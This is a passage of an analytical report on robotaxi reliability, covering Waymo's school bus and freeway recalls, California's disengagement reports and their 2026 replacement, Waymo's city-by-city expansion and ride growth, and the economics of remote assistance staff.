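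At least one of the later violations had a different cause, so repairing the August software fault could not have prevented it. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a bus and asked remote assistance whether the bus had active signals. A worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, states that five ordinary passenger vehicles also passed the bus.

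In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether the remedy had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update. The total number of incidents is confidential. This majority does not prove that the update failed, because the period after the update was much longer than the eight weeks before it.

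Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it has received no school bus citations since March. If that is complete, Austin went about 20 school weeks without one. By the rule of three, the rate there is below 0.15 a week, a tenth of what it was in autumn 2025. Waymo would have gained one nine on this kind of failure in roughly six months. However, citations are an imperfect measure because police and school districts do not issue one for every violation.

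### Did better methods make later nines cheaper?

Waymo's recall reports date the loop for three failures.

| Failure | First event listed | Waymo first restricted driving | Repaired software on all affected cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 22 September 2025 | Did not restrict it | After 56 days |
| Flooded faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development after 16 days |
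| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After 9 days or more | After 79 days |

For the school buses, 38 of the 56 days passed before Waymo decided to release the update. The construction-zone repair took two attempts, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After six cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix in April, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of planned closures. In May, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software had sometimes prioritized avoiding another hazard over avoiding the construction zone, an explanation similar to the one for the buses.

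These cases were serious enough for a recall, so fixing them probably took longer than an ordinary repair. But they show that automated flagging and generated simulation have not removed the weeks people spend on diagnosis and approval. They also show that developers have to repair faults that updates introduce as well as original ones.

Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work would require methods to keep improving. In the invented example in the previous section, each nine took ten times as many repairs as the last, so the work per repair would have to fall to a tenth each time. That could happen because tools do more of the work or because one round of training fixes many kinds of failure, and Waymo's newer methods plausibly help in both ways. Later nines would take less work than earlier ones only if the work per repair fell even faster, and Waymo has not published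 the figures that would show whether it has. The loop of finding and fixing failures is compatible with Karpathy's rule, and the recalls of 2025 and 2026 give little reason to think that the later nines have become easy.

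## What disengagement reports measured

Waymo has not published its failure rate for each version of its software, but for about ten years California made it and its competitors publish something similar. Under rules from 2014, every company testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report each disengagement and the miles its cars drove autonomously. Journalists ranked the companies by miles per disengagement. The Robot Report concluded from the 2017 figures that Waymo's cars were "hands down the most reliable" on California's roads. In April 2026 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) abolished the reports, explaining in its *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

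According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), the old rule had two main kinds of disengagement: the car detected a failure of its own technology, or safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Seven companies, including Google, Tesla and Bosch, had to file their first reports by 1 January 2016. ITS International (2016) reported that Bosch's two cars had disengaged 625 times in 942 miles, or about once every mile and a half. By 2020, the number of companies filing had grown to 29.

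Companies could leave out driving in other states, on private roads or in simulation, as well as systems below SAE level 3. They could also leave out cars operating under a deployment permit, which California requires for commercial service. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), which announced the last annual reports, says the DMV never designed the reports for comparing companies.

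### Ten years of scores

The table gives miles per disengagement in selected years for Waymo, Cruise (General Motors' robotaxi company) and Zoox (owned by Amazon). Each reporting year ended on 30 November.

| Reporting year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | – | – |
| 2017 | 5,600 | – | – |
| 2018 | 11,000 | – | – |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 |
| 2020 | 29,945 | 28,520 | 1,627 |
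| 2023 | 17,311 | No disengagements reported | 177,602 |
| 2025 | 19,234 | Closed | 60,682 |

All the figures come from the companies' filings. The 2016 score uses the mileage and disengagement count in IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, and the next two scores are in Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019). Crowe's *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (2021) compiles those for 2019 and 2020. The last two rows are from The Robot Report's *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (2024) and Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles Without Human Intervention*.

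A tenfold rise in the score is one nine, so the scores give a pace for each company.

| Company and years | Change in score | Nines gained | Years per nine at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2016–2020 | 5.8 times | 0.77 | 5.2 |
| Waymo, 2016–2025 | 3.8 times | 0.57 | 16 |
| Cruise, 2019–2020 | 2.3 times | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| Zoox, 2019–2025 | 38 times | 1.58 | 3.8 |

Karpathy's recollection of Tesla implied one nine every 20 to 30 months. Waymo improved at one-third to one-half that rate even in its good years, and it did not gain a full nine between 2016 and 2025.

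Under Karpathy's rule, a team of constant size should gain about the same number of nines each year. Waymo gained 0.04 nines in 2017, 0.29 in 2018, 0.08 in 2019 and 0.36 in 2020, and then its score fell. A larger team could explain a faster year, but the amount of engineering work can't explain a loss. Either Waymo's software got worse after 2020 or something besides the software affected the score. These scores aren't a fair test of Karpathy's rule, though, because they span less than one nine and the test streets changed over the period.

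Some of the scores also rest on very few events. Zoox gained two nines between 2020 and 2023, but its 2023 score is based on four disengagements, so the true figure could have been anywhere from about 69,000 to 650,000 miles per disengagement. AutoX, a Chinese company, came third in 2020 with a score based on only two disengagements. Cruise announced that it had none in the last three months of that year, which it called a tenfold improvement on the same months of 2019. At its average mileage, Cruise would have driven about 190,000 miles in those three months. By the rule of three, having no disengagements over that distance supports a score of at least 64,000, about five times Cruise's average for 2019.

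### Takeovers, test drivers and crashes

Toyota's cars disengaged every 2.4 miles in 2020, four nines behind Waymo's. Mercedes-Benz reported a disengagement every 26 miles that year and none in 2023. Differences that large are unlikely to come from software alone.

One reason is that companies decided for themselves which takeovers safety had required. After a test driver takes over, engineers can simulate what the car would have done otherwise. The Robot Report explained that if the simulated car handled the situation safely, some companies left the takeover out and others reported it. Cruise reported no disengagements in 583,624 miles with safety drivers for 2023. Taken at face value, that record was better than any score in the table. That October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian 20 feet, and the DMV suspended the company's permits.

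Test drivers also affected the score. In 2023 they started 191 of Waymo's 212 disengagements, and the software started the other 21. Counting only those 21 would raise Waymo's score to about 175,000 miles per disengagement, one nine higher for the same driving. That count would also be misleading, because the software doesn't hand over control when it fails to detect its own mistake.

A company that cautiously tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt will report a worse disengagement rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* warns that disengagements may also become rarer as drivers come to trust a car, even if the car hasn't changed. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes an earlier survey in which disengagements started by the software fell with experience while those started by drivers remained common. The paper takes this as a sign that people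 still did not trust the technology, but drivers may equally have been catching errors that the software missed.

A takeover did not necessarily prevent a crash. None of the 2,578 disengagements that nine companies reported for 2016 resulted in an accident, and a separate study found one accident per 178 disengagements. These figures count only accidents that happened despite a human at the wheel, so they do not show how many the human prevented. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) tried to estimate that number by simulating what would have happened without each takeover and listing the cases that ended in contact.

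The disengagement reports are consistent with very different crash rates, depending on how many takeovers prevented a crash. The company with the lowest disengagement rate in 2019 had 76 per million miles, while cars across the United States had about 4.7 crashes per million miles in 2018. If one takeover in 16 prevented a crash, that company's cars would have crashed about as often without test drivers as human drivers did, leaving aside any crashes the test drivers failed to prevent. If one in 160 did, the cars would have crashed about a tenth as often, which is a full nine better.

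All these influences can go into one formula. For each kind of road k, let s be its share of the test miles, f the number of times per mile that the car does something doubtful there, d the share of those moments that end in a takeover, and c the share of takeovers that the company reports. Then:

reported disengagements per mile = Σ sₖ × fₖ × dₖ × cₖ

Only f describes how well the software drives. A company can improve its score tenfold by improving f, but also by choosing easier roads, employing drivers who take over less readily or reporting fewer of its takeovers. Any count of how often people step in to correct a machine, including an AI agent, likewise depends on the people and the mix of tasks as well as on the system.

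### How Waymo's score fell while its service grew

Waymo's score fell by 42% between 2020 and 2023, and in 2025 it was still 36% below its peak. Over the same years Waymo went from no passenger service in California to more than a million trips a month there. Chance may explain part of the fall, since the 2020 score is based on 21 disengagements and the true figure could have been as low as about 20,000 miles per disengagement. A change in the streets where Waymo drove probably explains more of it. In 2016 most of its test miles were in and around Mountain View, which Waymo described in its filing as a typical suburban environment. By 2023 it had the largest and most varied service area of the three companies with the best scores.

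As Waymo's cars improved, its easier miles also dropped out of the count. Once a car could work without a driver in commercial service, the company no longer had to report its disengagements. The reports then covered only testing, which a company has most reason to do where it is not yet ready to remove the driver.

| | Miles per disengagement on easy streets | Miles per disengagement on hard streets | Share of testing on hard streets | Published score |
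|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 50,000 | 5,000 | 10% | 26,000 |
| After | 100,000 | 10,000 | 90% | 11,000 |

Software can become twice as good on every street while its score falls by more than half. Checking whether Waymo's software really improved while its score fell requires crash data, which do not depend on a test driver's judgement.

In February 2017, Waymo (2017) offered the latest disengagement report as one indication that it was making progress. Four years later it said the figures had "limited value" for assessing its software, noting that its testing covered different vehicles, software, environments and objectives. Waymo had its best disengagement score that year, so it was not excusing a poor result, although Cruise had almost caught up.

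A falling score can't be dismissed, but its cause can be unclear. Nuro, which makes self-driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, took this as evidence that the cars were not ready. Worse software could cause such a fall, but so could a new vehicle or harder tests, and the totals alone aren't enough to tell which did.

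### Tesla owners' tallies

Tesla reported no testing on California's roads in 2017 or 2020. Crowe explained that Tesla did not have to report on "Full Self-Driving", the driver-assistance system it sells to customers, because that system is SAE level 2. Some owners have recorded their own miles and takeovers and pooled the data online.

The contributors to such a tally are volunteers, and an owner who likes the software is more likely to keep using it and recording the results than one who gave up after a fright. Owners also choose where to use it, so if the car handled a junction badly last week, its owner may switch the system off before reaching that junction today. The tally then misses a failure at a place where the software is weak. Other habits bias the tally in the opposite direction. An owner may seek out the hardest junction in town to test a new version, or take over because the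 car is annoying the driver behind.

These biases can change from one software version to the next. Enthusiasts are likely to install an update first, so the tally may jump before the average owner has tried it. Comparing the same owners on the same routes before and after an update would remove much of this problem. But each owner would still decide what counts as a serious takeover, without the training that California requires of test drivers.

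### California's new reports

The DMV first planned to collect reports on more disengagements. Its April 2025 proposal, preserved as deleted text in a later draft (California DMV, 2026), would have covered any takeover that a test driver thought appropriate, whatever a simulation later showed. Companies would have had to file monthly and name the software version involved. With mileage for each version as well, outsiders could have begun to track how failure rates changed between releases.

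The industry opposed the plan, arguing that drivers often take over for routine reasons, and the DMV agreed and abandoned it. When the department explained its decision, it described the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode". That description fits the abandoned plan better, since the old rule covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety.

The rules the DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 replace disengagements with three kinds of event, which companies must report monthly along with their mileage. These reports become compulsory 120 days after the rules take effect.

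| Event | What counts | Which cars |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the software from driving reliably | Cars with a driver |
| Immobilization | A car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue until somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless cars |
| Hard braking | The car loses at least 3 metres per second of speed, braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Test cars, with or without a driver |

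Companies must report immobilizations in commercial service as well as in testing, which closes the largest gap in the old reports. Before this, the DMV learned of stranded cars only from news stories and social media, according to the California State Assembly. An immobilization is also easier to verify than a takeover, because other drivers can see a car blocking a lane.

People still influence the new counts. A company has to judge whether a test driver was responding to a malfunction or just being cautious. A stopped car does not count as immobilized if remote staff get it moving by answering a query from its software, so if two companies use the same software, the one with better remote staff will report fewer immobilizations.

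A car can also fail without triggering any of the three reports. When Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses, they did not get stuck or need to brake hard. Under separate California rules, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a notice to its manufacturer, which normally has 72 hours to pass it on to the DMV.

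## Waymo's route from a Phoenix pilot to many cities

Waymo's launches are a second record of its progress, alongside its disengagement score. A company can raise that score by driving on easier streets, but it can't fake whether it lets strangers ride on a given road with no driver. Each launch expanded the operating domain by adding a place, a kind of road or a larger group of passengers.

### Phoenix and the 62,000 minivans

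Google began testing in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, in 2016. In April 2017 Waymo invited local residents to apply for an early rider programme, which offered free rides with a test driver at the wheel. That November it announced that some of its minivans were driving around Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo launched a paid service with safety drivers in December 2018 and opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020, 35 months after the November 2017 announcement.

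Waymo had planned for much faster growth. On 31 May 2018 Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 Pacifica minivans for its driverless fleet. In *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2025) recalls being excited by the news because he believed large-scale commercial service was close.

Waymo bought far fewer than 62,000 Pacificas, and in 2023 it retired them in favour of electric Jaguars. According to FutureSearch, a forecasting service, Waymo's recall filings of November 2026 covered 4,488 vehicles, about 7% of 62,000. Waymo didn't break the agreement, which was for "up to" 62,000 cars, but it probably wouldn't have arranged to buy that many if it had expected to need only a few thousand eight years later.

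### From one city to fifteen

Waymo began carrying selected riders in San Francisco in 2021, with a specialist at the wheel. California let it charge for driverless rides across the city in August 2023, and Waymo opened the service to everyone in June 2024. Los Angeles followed in November 2024, Austin in March 2025 and Atlanta in June 2025. Riders in Austin and Atlanta must book through Uber, and Waymo plans to offer its own booking there from January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026).

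| City | Start of the work that led to the service | Driverless rides open to anyone | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix suburbs | 2016 | October 2020 | About 4½ years |
| San Francisco | 2021 | June 2024 | About 3 years |
| Los Angeles | Late 2022 | November 2024 | About 2 years |
| Austin | 2023 | March 2025 | About 2 years |
| Atlanta | 2024 | June 2025 | 1 to 1½ years |
| Tampa | November 2025 | October 2026 | 11 months |

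The start dates involve some judgement. Google's cars were already driving in Austin in 2015, so counting from the first test there gives almost ten years instead of two. Test cars were also driving in San Francisco long before 2021.

Waymo now follows a routine when it opens a new city. Waymo's *Servus München* (2026) describes the early steps, in which staff drive the cars manually, map the streets in detail, and then let the software drive with a specialist at the wheel. In American cities, Waymo next removes the specialist and carries its own employees as passengers. It then admits members of the public from a sign-up list, and finally opens the app to everyone.

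The later steps have become quicker. Waymo began admitting people from its lists in Dallas and Houston in February 2026 and opened both cities to everyone in August, after serving nearly 150,000 riders in Dallas and more than 100,000 in Houston. Waymo took about six weeks to do the same in San Diego and Tampa, from the start of September to 14 October.

In July 2026 Waymo announced that employees would soon ride without a driver in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Less than two months later it began admitting the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought the service to 14 cities (Electrek, *Waymo opens robotaxi rides to the public in 3 new cities*; Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Las Vegas opened later in September, bringing the total to 15.

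Counts of Waymo's cities differ slightly between reports because neighbouring cities can share a service area. For a single day in September, *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) gives 13 metropolitan areas and 14 cities, or 15 cities if San José counts separately from San Francisco.

Waymo also added airports one at a time, starting with Phoenix in 2022. It added San Antonio's airport in October 2026. It was still testing at Dallas Love Field in August.

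### Freeways opened and closed again

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, five years after its first public driverless service. It eventually offered them in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo suspended the rides from May to late July 2026 because of failures in construction zones.

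The problem continued after Waymo's software repair. On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety (Popa 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets.

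Waymo said nobody was hurt on US 101 and no car hit anything. The company is still testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no date for a decision. So the public had freeway rides for only nine or ten of the first twelve months, and the company with the most driverless experience in the United States has gone back to supervised driving on freeways.

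### How fast the service grew

Waymo gave about 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* (Harvey, 2025). FutureSearch collected later national figures of more than 400,000 in early February 2026, 500,000 in late March, and "over half a million" in mid-November.

Waymo's rides grew 25-fold in the 23 months from May 2023 to April 2025, an average doubling time of about 5 months. If rides grow from N₁ to N₂ over t months, the doubling time is t / log₂(N₂/N₁), which here is 23/4.64.

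| Date | Rides per week | Growth since the row above | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 10,000 | – | – |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 25 times | 5 months |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 2 times | 11 months |
| November 2026 | 550,000–700,000 (estimate) | 1.1–1.4 times | 16 months to nearly 5 years |

The last row uses FutureSearch's estimate because Alphabet gave no weekly figure with its July or October results. Waymo may have passed 600,000 without announcing it. But even at the top of the range, growth since March has been much slower than before.

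California's figures are consistent with this. Rides there averaged 357,000 a week in September 2026, and the monthly total was 50% higher than a year earlier, which implies a doubling time of 20 months. But Hubbard also found that September's weekly average was only 8% above the previous peak of 330,400, in April. At that pace, California's rides would take almost four years to double.

The California figures also give a rough minimum for the national total. Waymo provided about 500,000 rides nationally in late March and 330,400 in California in April, which leaves about 170,000 for the other states. If rides in those states had not grown by September, the national total would have been around 527,000. They probably did grow, because Waymo added cities there. The comparison is loose, since the months differ slightly and the national figure covers only paid rides.

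The pause in freeway access caused some of the slowdown. Average weekly rides in California fell to about 288,000 in July and August, then rose by 24% in September, after freeway access had returned. But September's rides were only slightly above April's, so the pause can't explain all of it. Waymo's fleet also grew by only 16% between June and November. Its weekly driverless mileage rose by about half between the second quarter and late November, but much of the extra driving in California was without passengers.

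Forecasts based on the early pace were too high. Harvey wrote in September 2025 that, if growth continued at the same rate, Waymo would probably reach a million rides a week by early 2026. Two more doublings of five months each would have taken the weekly total from 250,000 to a million in February, but the actual figure that month was a little over 400,000. Waymo set a target of a million by the end of 2026, which FutureSearch considers highly improbable. Each car gave roughly 130 rides a week in the spring, and at that rate a million rides would take about 7,700 cars.

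### Why growth came late and then fast

If a company requires five nines of reliability per mile before it will carry passengers through a dense city without a driver, it sells no driverless rides there at three or four nines. Once it reaches five, it can sell as many rides as its fleet can provide. Steady engineering progress would then produce years of almost no rides followed by a sudden rise.

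A threshold explains the shape of Waymo's growth, but it fits the dates better if each operating domain has its own. Waymo had crossed some threshold in suburban Phoenix by October 2020, yet two and a half years later it was still giving only about 10,000 rides a week. Quiet suburbs come first but have relatively few people who need a taxi. San Francisco and Los Angeles are harder to drive in and have far more demand, and rides rose sharply as Waymo opened them. Freeways also fit, since Waymo reached them last and has now withdrawn from them twice.

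This explanation is plausible but unproven. Waymo has not published failure rates for San Francisco in 2021 and 2023 that would show a threshold being crossed. Launch dates also depended on when regulators gave permission, so a launch date alone doesn't show whether the software had improved.

Waymo's newest vehicle, a cheaper van called the Ojai, has 42% fewer sensors than its predecessor and costs an estimated $75,000, according to Rallies' *Alphabet Guides $180B CapEx After 31% EPS Gain*. It arrived too late to explain Waymo's growth from 10,000 rides a week to 500,000, which Waymo achieved mostly with Jaguars. *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026) reports that all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles got access to the van only in August 2026, when growth had already slowed.

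The minivan plan is further evidence that a shortage of vehicles did not cause the late start. In 2018 Waymo had a manufacturer ready to supply 62,000 minivans but lacked the software to use them. Cheaper vehicles may matter more from now on. Service in Denver and San Diego opened with the new van, and Waymo began testing a Hyundai model in July 2026.

If most of what the software learned in Phoenix also works elsewhere, each new city should take less time than the last. The time did fall, from about four and a half years in Phoenix to 11 months in Tampa, but some of that fall must have other causes, such as more staff, a practised routine and states that require fewer permits.

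Waymo also chose cities that suited it. When it announced its Las Vegas service, it wrote that its software "easily adapts to the city" and called driving conditions there similar to those in cities where it already operated. This is evidence that the software's skill carries over to similar cities, but it doesn't show how long Waymo would need in a less similar city such as Boston.

The driving skill that Waymo's software carried over from earlier cities explains the company's growth in cities better than its growth in rides. In Herger's list of fleet sizes for September 2026, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix had at least 2,600 of about 3,800 cars. San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa had dozens each. Miami and the other cities that opened to the public in 2026 together had less than a fifth of the fleet. Most of the growth in rides therefore came from adding cars in a few large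 markets, which Waymo could do only after its software was good enough for them.

The threshold explanation also limits what ride counts can show about the march of nines. Weekly rides rose 50-fold between May 2023 and March 2026, but that does not mean reliability improved 50-fold or additional nines suddenly became easier to achieve. Reliability could have improved at the same pace throughout, including the years when almost nobody outside Phoenix could ride.

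### What the service still does not do

The service areas on Herger's list add up to about 1,600 square miles for Waymo at the start of September 2026. The October expansion described by Lambert brought the total to more than 1,800, including new territory from Manhattan Beach to Torrance in Los Angeles and as far north as La Jolla in San Diego. The larger total is about 0.05% of US land area, but a much larger share of the population lives there.

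All 15 cities are in the South or the West. Waymo has no public service in New York, Chicago, Boston, Seattle or Washington. Future Transport News reported that Waymo planned to open in Detroit, Las Vegas and San Diego in 2026, but Detroit is not among the 15. Waymo also doesn't serve small towns or the countryside. Abroad, it has plans for London, Munich and Singapore, and hopes to open to the public in Munich towards the end of 2027.

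Waymo's public service remains largely untested in snow. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) said its cars could handle rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures, but that the company was still validating them for snow. By then, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy places, compared with the more than 100 million driverless miles its software draws on. Waymo also said it would set guidelines for operating in local winter conditions, so it could open in a snowy city without committing to drive in every storm.

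Denver is Waymo's first city with regular heavy snow, and public service opened there in September, so it has not yet been through a winter. Even in the Bay Area, which Waymo knows well, it paused service because of storms on 23 November 2026 and began gradually restarting two days later.

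## Remote staff, limited areas and safe stops

A company can run cars without drivers before the software can handle everything, but it has to keep them out of places and conditions the software can't cope with. Waymo, for example, paused its Bay Area service during the November 2026 storms. Within those limits, a car also needs a safe way to stop when its software can't determine what to do, and remote staff who can respond to its requests for help. These measures reduce the risk of crashes but lead to delays, lost rides and spending on wages.

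Companies usually widen the limits in steps. Cruise (2022) told California's utilities regulator that it had first proved its cars in simple environments. It then proposed to carry passengers at up to 35 mph and at any hour, starting with 100 cars.

A safe stop, which engineers call a "minimal risk condition", usually means pulling over or coming to a controlled halt. Stopping can also do harm. Fortune (2024) reported that the Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in October 2023 did so while trying to pull over.

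None of this helps when the software makes a mistake without detecting it, as it did when Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. Undetected mistakes must therefore be very rare before a company removes the driver, but requests for help can be common. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote assistance about 800 times as often as they collide. If Waymo had waited to remove drivers until those stops were as rare as collisions, it would have needed almost three more nines.

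### One request for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car approaching a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern. The software can't identify the closed lane, so it sends a question to remote assistance. An available worker with the right certification can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a 3D picture of what the software has detected. The worker tells the car which lane is closed. The software checks the answer against the car's sensor data and decides whether and how to proceed.

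In harder cases the worker can propose a path for the car or ask it to use a particular lane. In one of Waymo's examples, a worker helped a car on a narrow, blocked street make room for a truck by guiding it onto a private driveway, which the software normally avoids.

Seven companies described their remote staff in 2026 letters to US senator Edward Markey. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Markey's office, says all seven refused to disclose how often their cars need help. According to Waymo's letter, its staff answer the software's requests within seconds on average, and the software resolves the vast majority of questions before the answer arrives. The software also sends requests when it could confidently proceed without help. A count of requests would therefore overstate how much the cars depend on people, which may be one reason companies keep it private.

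If a Waymo car loses its connection to remote staff, it looks for a place to pull over, but if it is still connected, it may wait where it is until a worker becomes free. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, requires that a truck stay safe if nobody responds, for example by pulling off the freeway.

Sometimes advice isn't enough, and a person has to get into the car and drive it away. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) described a police officer doing this at an emergency scene. The officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute to switch off the automation and drive it into a garage.

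### Advice and remote driving

A remote assistant gives the software information or suggestions, while a remote driver steers, brakes and accelerates the car. Waymo says it has never used remote driving on the road. It has built a tool that would let a worker move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla says in its letter that its staff may drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort, taking control only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped.

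Remote driving is much more sensitive to connection delays than remote advice is. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the median one-way delay at 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Over the slower link, even if a remote driver reacted instantly, the car would travel 22 feet at 30 mph, or 7 feet at 10 mph, between an event and the arrival of the response. Late advice is less dangerous because the software checks the road again before acting on it.

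*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post critical of Tesla, found five federal crash reports in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi. Three of the crashes happened after Tesla removed its in-car monitors in January 2026. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took over. In one of these four, in Houston, the car had stopped on a dead-end street. The operator drove it onto a grassy slope and into a tree stump at 2 mph, according to Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*.

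Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. Those companies' staff don't drive remotely, so this doesn't show that they make fewer mistakes. The five reports aren't enough to calculate a crash rate for Tesla's remote operators, because Tesla hasn't said how often they drive.

Advice from remote workers can also cause a dangerous manoeuvre. In Austin, a worker's wrong answer led a Waymo car to pass a school bus. Markey's office argued that this case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore unsafe advice. The software can reject a path that would hit something its sensors detect, but it has much less reason to reject an answer to a question it couldn't resolve itself.

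### How many cars can one worker serve?

Suppose a car averages v miles per hour and asks for help every m miles, and each request takes t minutes of a worker's time. The car makes v/m requests an hour, which take vt/m minutes of work. A worker who spends a share u of each hour on requests has 60u minutes available, so the number of cars that one worker can serve is:

N = 60um / vt

The table below assumes cars that average 15 mph, requests that take one minute, and workers who are busy half the time and earn $30 an hour. With those numbers, N = 2m.

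| Miles between requests | Cars per worker | Workers on duty for 3,000 cars on the road | Labour cost per mile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver in every car | 1 | 3,000 | $2.00 |
| 5 | 10 | 300 | 20 cents |
| 50 | 100 | 30 | 2 cents |
| 500 | 1,000 | 3 | 0.2 cents |

Further nines cut costs after the driver is gone, but each saves a tenth as much as the one before. Replacing the driver with remote staff who get a request every 5 miles saves $1.80 per mile, the next nine saves 18 cents, and the one after that saves 1.8 cents. If Karpathy is right that each nine takes the same amount of work, a company soon has little reason to pursue another one just to save on remote staff.

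In 2023, Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quoted Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, as saying that remote staff were assisting the cars 2–4% of the time, which was already so little that reducing it further would not save much money. Cruise had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, which suggests that assistants were busy between 30% and 80% of the time.

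The table leaves out the cost of retrieving cars. If one request in 60 leads to an hour of roadside work, retrieval takes as much labour as all the remote answers combined. Reducing the number of stranded cars may therefore save more than reducing the number of questions.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or 43 cars per worker. But not all of those cars were driving at once. The fleet drove about 4 million miles a week. At an average of 15 mph, that means about 1,600 cars were on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per worker, which is only slightly more than Cruise's 15 to 20.

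Waymo's staffing is therefore weak evidence of how often its cars request help. Each worker on duty covered an average of 340 miles of driving per hour. If each request took one minute and workers were busy half the time, 70 people could handle one request per 11 miles driven. The true interval may be much longer, because some of the 70 deal with collisions, police and towing, and Waymo needs spare staff for busy hours.

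Waymo says the number of requests per mile has fallen materially, but gives no figures. Motional, another robotaxi developer, told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. This is good evidence that its software got better at handling those obstacles, but it doesn't show how much the total number of remote interactions fell.

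Large fleets have an advantage because their remote workers can share one queue. If requests arrive at random and a lone worker is busy half the time, half of the cars that ask for help will have to wait. With 70 workers who are each busy half the time, a car will almost never have to wait, because all 70 would have to be busy at once, and on average only 35 are. This holds only if cars need help independently of one another.

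### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes also sent a worker a request to confirm that it was safe to cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company had set up these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

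According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave the regulator, its cars began to detect dark traffic signals around noon and at first had no notable trouble. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 pm and began parking its cars or recalling them to depots.

If requests arrive for an hour at 1.5 times the rate staff can answer them, a backlog builds up, and a car that asks at the end of that hour will wait 30 minutes. Waiting cars can also block each other. An analysis from Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, noted that some robotaxis were doing this, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order. That is difficult when remote staff handle each car separately.

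The total number of requests that day probably wasn't the main problem. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. Even if every crossing had produced a request, that would average about 11 a minute over the 11 hours to 11 pm, and 70 workers taking a minute per request could answer 70 a minute. Either requests peaked far above the average, or they took much longer than a minute to answer, or Waymo had too few qualified people available. The company has not published the figures that would show which explanation is right.

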